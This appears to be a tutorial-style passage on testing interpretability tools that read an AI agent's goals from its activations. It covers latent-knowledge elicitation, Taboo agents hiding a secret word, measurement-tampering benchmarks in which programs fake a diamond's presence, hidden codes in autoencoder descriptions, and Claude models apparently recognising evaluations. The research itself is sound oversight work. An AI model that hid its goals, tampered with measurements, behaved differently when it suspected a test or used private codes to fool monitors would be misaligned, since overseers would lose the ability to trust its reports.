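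Training on random labels tests whether an interpreter could have memorised its answers. The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. A powerful probe can do this by recognising the word and remembering its usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang therefore assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained identical probes on these labels.

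| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random labels selectivity. The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one learned the random labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is the weakest evidence that the activations represent parts of speech.

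In the crystal experiment, each network has its own symbols for the colours, so each network-symbol pair acts as a word. The researchers can assign every pair a random colour and train a second interpreter on those labels. If the second interpreter scores well on the networks it was trained on, this kind of interpreter can memorise pairs, and the real one may have done so. An interpreter can't have memorised the pairs of a new network, so only scores on the training networks need this control.

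A variant tests for a particular shortcut by shuffling labels only among examples where the shortcut would give the same answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from a language model's internal states. Success was more common at some positions in the text, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising a state's position. To test for this, the paper shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, and their AUC was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. Researchers who suspect that an interpreter is using the layout of the grid could shuffle colours among runs with the same layout.

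There are two objections to Hewitt and Liang's method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but a word's random label never changes, so the control task may be unrealistically simple. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes did much worse on random labels when reading a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe's ability to memorise. A high control score is a reason to be suspicious of the real score, but not proof that the interpreter memorised anything.

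### Blind spots

An interpreter can also fail to report something that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) describes an experiment with Taboo agents that hid one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Bersia and Gaintseva trained Activation Oracles on the usual questions but took the activations from a Taboo agent instead of the original model. The table shows how often oracles found the secret word of agents that were trained only on Taboo data and gave helpful hints.

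| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Agent hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Agent hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle was worst at finding the word that had been in all its training activations, probably because it learned to ignore a word that was there whatever the correct answer was. When Bersia and Gaintseva tested oracles on agents hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" agent gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on the "moon" agent did the reverse.

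A linear probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's late-layer activations far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability, which suggests that the oracle represents the word internally but its later layers keep it out of the answer.

The 94% is high partly because some of the activations came from hints, and any reader can often guess "moon" from a hint about the moon. But the oracle trained on the original model also did well when these agents wrote uninformative text. With agents trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. The experiment covers only one base model and five words, so nobody knows how common such blind spots are. Still, anyone who adapts an interpreter to a suspect agent should keep the unadapted version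 and compare the two versions' reports.

### Reading the results for the crystal agents

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the researchers' crystal interpreter did badly on new networks, so they retrained it on many more. They test it on 20 new networks that pursue all five colours equally often, so guessing is right 20% of the time. They record activations twice in each run, before the first move and halfway to the crystal. The input-only baseline is given the grid at the time of the recording, including the agent's position, and the behaviour-only baseline is also given the moves so far. For the swap, the researchers give the interpreter activations from the same network in the same grid, recorded while the network was pursuing another colour.

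| Test | Before the first move | Halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 58% | 81% |
| Input only | 21% | 44% |
| Behaviour only | 20% | 77% |
| Swapped activations, report matches the new colour | 57% | 79% |
| Swapped activations, report matches the old colour | 11% | 6% |
| Shuffled activations | 20% | 21% |
| Untrained interpreter | 22% | 26% |

The interpreter's 58% accuracy before the first move is better evidence that its answers come from the agent's internals than its 81% halfway to the crystal. At the halfway point, a program that uses only the agent's moves gets 77%, so most of the interpreter's score could come from behaviour. Before the first move, neither baseline does better than guessing, and the interpreter is right almost three times as often.

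The swap rules out the possibility that the interpreter scored 58% by recognising the network or the grid. Both stay the same, so an interpreter that relied on recognising either one would have kept reporting the old colour, but its reports changed to the new colour. Shuffling the activations reduces the score to chance, which means the answers can't be inferred from the questions alone. The untrained interpreter scores 22%, which shows that the skill came from training.

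The interpreter scores 93% on the networks it was trained on, and a copy trained on random colours scores 61% on the same networks. Memorising could account for much of the 93%, so the researchers should leave that score out of their claims.

The interpreter might still be inferring the goal from the agent's next move. If the activations encode "about to go left" and the only crystal on the left is green, the interpreter could infer "green" from the move alone. To test this, the researchers build grids in which all five crystals lie to the left, so every goal calls for the same first move. The interpreter scores 52% on these grids, so the next move can explain only a little of its success.

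The interpreter's 58% accuracy varies by colour. It is right for 68% of the runs in which the agent pursues red, yellow, green or blue, but for only 18% of the purple ones, so a report of another colour is poor evidence that the agent isn't pursuing purple. A linear probe, trained on the same activations as the interpreter and tested on the same new networks, identifies purple 86% of the time, so the activations contain the information needed to identify it.

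## What agreement shows where the describer is ignorant or wrong

The crystal interpreter gets its answers from the agent's activations, but it might be using them to predict what the describer would write. This would change its reports only where the describer is ignorant or wrong, which is where people most need an interpreter.

### Two interpreters with the same score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. For each plan it considers, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans with good-looking videos would replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second network to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the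 diamond still in the room?" A person who watches the video supplies the training labels.

Their argument carries over to any interpreter and describer:

1. The describer's label depends on what the describer can observe and understand.
2. Researchers train and test the interpreter only on cases where they are confident that the label is true.
3. A direct translator reports what the agent's internal state represents. If the agent has the facts right, this is the true answer in those cases, so it matches the label.
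4. A describer imitator reports what the describer would say, so it matches the label too.
5. The two therefore give the same answers in training and in testing, and agreement can't tell them apart.
6. They give different answers where the describer is mistaken, and the test contains no such cases.

The argument doesn't show that training will produce an imitator, and Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which of the two would result. But false labels in the training data favour the imitator, as with the corner-seeking agent.

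### A goal the describer can't name

Suppose every crystal has a weight as well as a colour. The agent's input includes the weights, but the describer is a person whose screen shows only colours. The agent has learned to collect the heaviest crystal, which was green in every grid the describer watched. The describer's label is "green", and an imitator also reports "green". A direct translator should report "the heaviest crystal", or at least that the goal is not green crystals. As with Agent B, the permitted answers must allow such a report.

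In such cases, Christiano and colleagues ask only for correct answers to questions that people already understand, and they don't require an AI to explain concepts that people lack. By that standard, the interpreter needn't explain weight to the describer, but it should answer "no" to "Is the agent after green crystals?"

The argument may apply less directly to goals than to diamonds. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the outside world and set aside claims about what an AI is "trying" to do. A diamond is either in the room or not, but researchers can establish an agent's goal only by testing the agent in many grids. The agent might also collect heavy crystals without any internal state that represents this as its goal, in which case a direct translator would have no goal to translate.

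On their account, one sign that a model knows a fact is that some feature of its computation correlates with the fact and helps the model perform well. Nothing can correlate with a goal that never varies, so a network that pursues weight in some runs and colour in others is a better test case than an agent with one fixed goal, because something inside the network must differ between the runs.

### How much each report changes the odds

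Suppose the researchers start with odds of 1 to 4 that their interpreter is a direct translator rather than a describer imitator. After seeing some reports, they should update these odds by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(reports if translator) / P(reports if imitator)

If both hypotheses predict every label, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 however many reports match.

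Suppose the researchers held back some cases where they know the agent's goal and know that the describer gets it wrong. A direct translator would be right in 95% of these cases and an imitator in 10%, by luck. Each correct report then multiplies the odds that the interpreter is a direct translator by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Three correct reports multiply the odds by about 857, raising them from 1:4 to about 214:1.

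One wrong report multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.90, or 1/18, so two correct reports and one wrong one leave the odds at only about 1.25 to 1. If an imitator could be right half the time, as with some yes/no questions, three correct reports would bring the odds to just 1.7 to 1. The three reports should come from three different networks so that they are independent.

### Imitating someone better informed

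An interpreter that imitated the researchers instead of the describer would also pass this test, because the researchers know the true goals in the held-back cases. Christiano and colleagues raise this problem for one of their own proposals, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the person watching the video, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing wrong. The output of an interpreter that imitates this observer will contradict the operator's label, but the output of one that imitates an ideally careful observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, will match it. That second interpreter would still fail if the AI exploited physics that no person understands.

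The odds calculation can't rule out that the interpreter imitates the researchers. Correct reports in the held-back cases are equally likely whether it imitates them or translates, so those reports don't change the odds between the two hypotheses.

The test still rules out imitation of the describer, or of anyone who knows no more than the describer. Researchers can rule out more by controlling what evidence exists. In a grid where the heaviest crystal is green, an agent that seeks the heaviest crystal can make the same moves as one that seeks green crystals. When it does, no observer could tell from the grid and the moves which goal the agent has. If the interpreter reliably reports "heaviest" for the first agent and "green" for the second, it must be using the agents' internals. It may still be predicting what the researchers would write, but that is a problem only where the researchers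 are wrong about the goal. Passing therefore supports trusting the interpreter beyond what the describer knows, but not beyond what the researchers know.

### Can training favour translation?

No test can check an interpreter on facts the researchers don't know, so Christiano and colleagues also look for training methods that would produce a direct translator even when an imitator matches every label. They reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where they did this work, later offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to the Center's *ELK prize results*, which also gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. The table covers six ideas from the two documents.

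| Proposal | Why it might favour a translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer simple interpreters | An imitator needs a model of how the describer thinks, while a translator needs only a dictionary | The dictionary grows with the complexity of the agent, but the model of the describer doesn't |
| Prefer fast interpreters | A translator can reuse conclusions the agent has already reached | The describer's reasoning may be quick to reproduce |
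| Prefer interpreters that use early stages of the agent's computation | The agent works out that a thief took the diamond before it works out what the camera will show | If the thief rigs the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | As a thief hides the room faster and faster, an imitator's answer flips once the camera misses the trick | The agent may store facts in a form like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
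| Reward answers that help another model reconstruct the agent's state | True answers carry useful information | The interpreter can pass on a code through answers that nobody can check |
| Train on a series of better and better describers | The interpreter may extrapolate to the truth | It may imitate a describer slightly better than any in the series |

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues found the case against fast interpreters less conclusive than the earlier cases. A translator for the crystal agents needs a dictionary of only a few entries, so a preference for simplicity might well be enough. A translator for an agent that plans in concepts unlike ours would need a much longer dictionary. Success with simple test agents is therefore weak evidence that the same training would produce a translator for a complicated agent.

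Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried something close to the last proposal. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward function gave some credit for agreeing with users who were wrong, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale that ran from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. When the test prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of 0, the model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without these descriptions. The method failed in three of nine repetitions.

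The Alignment Research Center had predicted that a model trained this way would behave badly when told about an evaluator absent from the training data, but it behaved fairly well in six of the nine repetitions. This was an easier test than one with a describer that lacks a concept altogether, because the model could presumably already add single digits and 0 is not far below 0.5.

### Experiments that separate truth from labels

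In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models whose answers sometimes differ from the truth. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake if it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

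Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only Alice's prompts and the easiest quarter of the questions. Such a probe might track either the truth or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same for Alice. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the two often differ.

The best kind of probe had an AUC of 0.79 at identifying the true answer. Probes trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on true answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best kind recovered about three quarters of the gap. The share recovered ranged from 92% on which hemisphere a city is in to 40% on science questions.

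The choice of layer made a large difference. In the middle layers, probes usually tracked the truth, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's answer. A good score on Alice's questions did not reliably predict whether a probe would track the truth or the model's answer, as the argument about agreement implies. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. Their rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so researchers could use it and still test the probe fairly on those prompts.

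These results are more encouraging for probes than for interpreters. A linear probe only picks out a direction in the activations, whereas an interpreter built from a language model can reason about what a describer would write. Also, the wrong answer that the probes might have learned was the model's own output, not a mistaken label.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) puts the mistakes into the labels. In one of its four datasets, short Python programs may remove a "diamond" from a "vault". Three measurements check the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. A program can take the diamond and still pass all three checks by leaving an equally hard rock and rewriting the code that reports the shine and the contents.

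The training data had 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements indicated a diamond that wasn't there, and in 40% all three correctly indicated one. A detection method had to rank the real diamonds above the fake ones without access to the true labels. A model trained only to predict the measurements imitates the describer by design.

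Some methods beat the simple ones on most of the datasets, but none matched a model trained on the true labels. In a dataset of stories about AI systems with profit targets, probes trained on the trusted examples did worse than chance because they tended to rank faked profits above real ones. In another dataset, about whether short programs were correct, no method closed much of the gap to the model trained on the true labels.

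The best method on the stories used a probe trained to recognise when the measurements contradicted each other. Something similar may work for goals if researchers have several describers with different blind spots. If one describer labels a goal "green" and another labels it "heaviest", an interpreter may learn from the case what a mistaken label looks like.

### What later experiments found

Later work has made these results look less secure. Mallen and colleagues had also trained detectors to flag Bob's prompts as unusual, with an average AUC of up to 0.95. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by flagging prompts without it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 32 and tested on names that the detectors had not seen. When they compared one detector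 across question sets, it did better with the extra names on only one set and often did much worse. No detector they tried worked for all models and tasks.

Probes and prompts can also track something more prominent than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a language model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, with a note that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, whether they had learned from easy examples or without labels. When the researchers asked whether public statements were factually correct, nearly every method tracked the statements' political leaning instead. The describer's beliefs could be just as prominent to an interpreter.

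*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that used no human labels and reached 80% accuracy on a task where people were right only 60% of the time. Training on true labels did no better. The method failed when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model could not guess this preference. An interpreter might come up with "heaviest" by itself, but an odd goal could be as hard to guess as the preference for poems about the sun.

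Weak-to-strong generalization, a related field, studies stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones. The stronger model often outperforms its teacher, but *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that it still falls short of models trained on true labels. More data may not help, since *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth.

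Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyzed small networks mathematically in *From Linear to Nonlinear* and found that a stronger model can correct its teacher's mistakes early on, then get worse as training continues. An interpreter might likewise begin by translating the agent's goals and end up imitating the describer, so researchers should save copies of it at several points in training and test them all.

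### A deliberately limited describer

Researchers can build the same kind of gap for goals by giving the describer less information than they have. Suppose each crystal network can pursue the red, yellow, green or heaviest crystal, depending on a symbol at the start of the run. The describer is a program that looks at which crystals a network collected over a set of runs and names what those crystals had in common. Some grids are foggy, and the networks can sense weights through the fog but the describer can't.

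1. The researchers train the interpreter on clear grids with all four goals, and on foggy grids with only the three colour goals. All of these labels are true.
2. They choose the layer, the wording of the question and the length of training using more cases of the same kinds.
3. They test the interpreter on foggy grids in which the network is after the heaviest crystal. In each set of runs, the heaviest crystal always has the same colour, so the describer's label is that colour and is false. The researchers score the reports against the goal they trained into the network, which they have checked in other foggy grids where the heaviest crystal varied in colour.
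4. For comparison, they train one interpreter on true labels for every kind of case, including weight goals in fog, and another on the describer's labels for every kind of case.

A translator and an imitator both fit the training data perfectly. The imitator reports "heaviest" only in clear grids and reports a colour whenever there is fog. The fog has to be part of the network's input, because otherwise the interpreter couldn't detect when the describer couldn't see the weights. But fog is also as obvious a clue as the name "Alice", which makes imitation easy to learn. An interpreter could also fail without representing the describer at all, by learning never to answer "heaviest" in fog, and its reports would be no more useful than the imitator's.

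The table gives invented results for 20 networks that none of the interpreters had trained on. "Ordinary cases" are the kinds of cases described in the first step.

| Training labels | Ordinary cases: matches the describer | Held-back cases: true goal | Held-back cases: describer's false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describer's, all true | 94% | 61% | 33% |
| Describer's, 2% false | 94% | 35% | 59% |
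| Describer's, for every kind of case | 95% | 7% | 90% |
| True, for every kind of case | 94% | 88% | 6% |

Agreement in ordinary cases is almost the same for all four interpreters, although one nearly always outputs the hidden goal and another almost never does. The interpreter trained on true labels scores 88%, so the networks' activations contain enough information for that score. By the measure Mallen and colleagues used for their probes, the interpreter in the top row recovers (61 − 7)/(88 − 7), or about 67%, of the gap. With 2% false labels in the training data, the share recovered falls to about 35%.

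A score of 61% is lower than a good translator would get and higher than an imitator would. The interpreter may be translating for some networks and imitating for others. If it were right 95% of the time for 12 of the networks and 10% of the time for the other eight, its average would be 61%. The researchers should therefore check the score for each network before calling the interpreter a translator or an imitator.

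The describer in this design can recognise a weight goal in clear grids, so the interpreter learns the word "heaviest". To test a goal that the describer has no word for, the researchers would hide the weights everywhere and leave weight goals out of the training data. They would then ask the interpreter only whether the network is after green crystals. The correct answer is "no" for a network that collects a green crystal because that crystal is the heaviest, and "yes" for one that is after green crystals. The test should again include equal numbers of both.

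The researchers should test several blind spots besides weight, because the results of Roger and colleagues varied so much between datasets. They could include an agent that fools the describer, for example by painting a red crystal green before collecting it. They should also vary the complexity of the hidden goal, because translation should become harder to learn as the goal gets more complicated, while imitation stays about as easy. If the interpreter recovers 67% of the gap for "the heaviest crystal" but only 20% for a goal that combines weight, distance and the order of collection, the researchers shouldn't rely on it for an agent whose goal may be even more complicated.

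## Testing reports by intervention and prediction

To test an interpreter on a describer's blind spots, researchers need agents whose real goal they know. When nobody knows the goal, they can still check whether a report contains enough information to rebuild the agent's activations, whether it changes when they change the agent, and whether it helps predict what the agent will do.

### Rebuilding the activations

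Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, as Anthropic points out, so nobody can check a description of one directly. The company instead counts a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this the training signal for their natural language autoencoders, which they published in May 2026. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent processes some text. The researchers record its activation h at one token, in a middle or late layer, and scale it to length 1.
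2. The verbaliser, an adapted copy of the agent, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. The reconstructor, another adapted copy, reads only this description and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. The training algorithm computes the loss, which is the average of |h − ĥ|² over many activations. It adjusts the reconstructor by ordinary regression, and it trains the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, rewarding descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

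Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained. Let h̄ be the average activation. Then

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the reconstructor eliminates a fraction 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the error. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

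The descriptions also became more informative as this figure rose. On five tests with known answers, scores improved during training for all three models, although some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test. But the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained the least variance of the three and did best on four of the five tests. This comparison is loose because the agents differ, but it's a reason not to rank interpreters by how much variance they explain.

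### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false report

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. The proof is short. Let V be the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, and let σ be a rule that swaps the words "red" and "green" wherever they occur. Build a new verbaliser that applies σ to everything V writes, and a new reconstructor that undoes the swap before reading. For every activation,

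R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The new pair rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the old one, but if the old pair's reports about red and green crystals were true, the new pair's are all false.

Trained autoencoders can develop private codes of this sort. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes whose content he knew exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false words. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser, the share of false words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true words kept their effect.

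Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. This is good evidence against a code in the wording or order, but weaker evidence against a consistent swap of two meanings, which could survive a paraphrase.

A more ordinary problem is that the general subject of a text may be enough to rebuild most of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a judge model to check the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about the text the agent was reading. The claims covered themes, people or other entities, and details such as quotations, and those about themes were true more often than those about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the autoencoder wrongly named a particular chronicle as one of the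 text's sources. Overall, a substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat through training while reconstruction improved.

When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim usually increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim increased the error more if the claim was related to the text. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. These results cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check against that text. The researchers say they don't know how often claims about the model's own thinking are false.

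Dingeto found an even weaker link between details and reconstruction in a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share is probably higher, because his method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time in a control.

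Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can pick out an activation without correctly describing what it does. Their example is a description with two parts. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, replacing the second with a false account of the activation's purpose would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

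Goals are especially vulnerable to this problem because they may explain very little of the variance in an activation. Suppose the layout of the grid explains 60% of the variance in a crystal network's activations, and the colour the network is pursuing explains 2%. Suppose also that there are five possible colours and the network encodes them symmetrically.

| Description | Variance explained |
|---|---|
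| Right layout, right colour | 0.62 |
| Right layout, no colour | 0.60 |
| Right layout, wrong colour | 0.57 |
| Right colour only | 0.02 |

A description with a false goal and a good account of the layout scores 0.57, while one that gives only the true goal scores almost nothing. The total score is therefore useless for deciding whether to believe the reported colour. The researchers can learn more by inserting each of the five colours into the same description and seeing which version rebuilds the activation best. This works only if the reconstructor links each word to the right colour.

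Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from such descriptions. For about 95 conversations with each of two open models, a language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of the conversation and up to eight rivals with one or two details changed. A judge model read the autoencoder's description and had to pick the true account. Because a line-up can give away its answer, he measured the gain over a floor:

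gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the judge's score when it reads a description from a different conversation. The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when the judge read the conversation itself. The same descriptions were much better for telling conversations apart. Good reconstruction is therefore evidence that a description belongs to a particular activation, but only weak evidence that any one statement in it is true.

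### Editing a report and steering the agent

If a report correctly describes something that affects the agent's choices, changing that thing should change the choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyming couplet. Opus 4.6 had to complete a poem whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit.

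The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a vector Δ. They then added this to the model's activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α · |h| · Δ/|Δ|

α sets the strength of the intervention. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

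Adding a vector derived from the word "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem by using a system prompt with a formula that rewards even numbers, while the user asks for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description of a token at the end of the formula, then steered the model at that token alone with the difference between the vectors for the two descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the word it inserted.

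Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld think a weaker conclusion is safer. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers were penalised. On that reading, the state influences the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The effect also depends on details of the prompt and sampling, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

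An unfaithful interpreter could pass this test, because the steering vector comes from the reconstructor. A person could write "even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalised" without looking at any activation, pass both sentences through the reconstructor, and probably steer the model about as well. Success shows that the reconstructor turns these words into activations that influence the model as expected, but not that the verbaliser read the original belief from the model. Here the verbaliser could have guessed the belief from the prompt.

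A stricter test would remove the reported goal without adding another. Suppose the report for a crystal network is "green". The researchers pass the report through the reconstructor with and without the colour, subtract the difference from the network's activations, and count how often the network still goes to green. They repeat this with "blue" and the other colours. If the report is true, removing "green" should disrupt the network's choices much more than removing "blue", and the reverse should happen if its goal is actually blue.

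A faithful interpreter can fail an intervention test if researchers intervene in the wrong place. In the rhyme experiment, the researchers also replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an autoencoder for the layer in which earlier work had located the planning, it consistently produced "mouse". An agent may also store its goal in several places, so that changing one copy doesn't change its behaviour.

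### Changing the goal and rereading the report

Researchers can also change the agent's goal and check whether the report changes with it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* did this with Taboo agents. The autoencoder described the difference between each agent's activations and those of the original model, and for most agents its descriptions included the secret word. Training the autoencoder further on such differences improved its results for agents it hadn't trained on.

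An interpreter could do this just by detecting the trace of narrow fine-tuning. Comparing the agent before and after training can't rule this out, but tracking the agent during training may. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers take a network that collects green crystals and retrain it to collect red ones. They save a copy every 200 updates and test two interpreters on each copy.

| Updates | Agent takes red | Interpreter X reports "red" | Interpreter Y reports "red" |
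|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 200 | 8% | 11% | 70% |
| 400 | 47% | 44% | 92% |
| 600 | 91% | 87% | 95% |
| 800 | 97% | 94% | 96% |

Both interpreters would look good if the researchers tested only the first and last copies. On the copies in between, X's reports follow the agent's behaviour, while Y mostly reports "red" for an agent that still goes to green. Y may be responding to some sign of the new training, or it may have detected a new goal that was forming but didn't yet control the agent's moves. Y's early reports would still be false under the definition of a goal used here, but they could be a useful warning.

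Retraining can also make a faithful interpreter fail, because it changes how the agent stores information. Dingeto found that the accuracy of linear probes fitted to a model fell nearly to chance after the model was trained for 1,500 more steps. The information was still there, since a simple remapping of the activations restored the probes' accuracy. If an interpreter's reports stop making sense after the agent's goal changes, the researchers should first check whether the interpreter can still report things that haven't changed, such as the layout of the grid.

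### Shifting a belief that nobody can observe

For some states, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested, no behaviour settles what the right report would be, and nobody can observe the state directly. But researchers can make changes that ought to raise or lower this suspicion and see whether the reports change in the same direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6 in three ways, again having their judge check 50 descriptions from each transcript.

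They compared 16 evaluations with transcripts from real use. In 10 of the evaluations, the autoencoder indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The 5% threshold is roughly the rate at which the judge flagged Anthropic's internal coding transcripts. There were only 50 of those, so their true rate could be as high as about 14%, which is well below 26% but above 6% or 7%.

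**Steering.** The researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't, and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding the vector increased the model's measured test awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector reduced it on all six. They also looked at older transcripts from nine evaluations in which they had only subtracted the vector. Six showed almost no test awareness to begin with. On the other three, it fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

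Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results are stronger together than any one alone, and the researchers didn't need to know what the model believed in any single case. But they tested only the direction of the change. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, measured awareness of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

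Šekrst and Geld object that the results show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it has the format of a benchmark, would differ in the same way. An interpreter that reported "this is an evaluation" whenever it detected a multiple-choice format could pass both the comparison with real use and the test with realistic prompts. The steering experiment avoids that problem because it didn't alter the prompts. But the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so the autoencoder may partly have been describing the vector itself.

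A better check would use prompts that separate format from the agent's belief that it is being tested. An exam question might come with convincing evidence that a student needs the answer, and a casual request with a clue that the user is a researcher running a test. An interpreter that tracks the belief should report suspicion of a test more often for the casual request than for the exam question.

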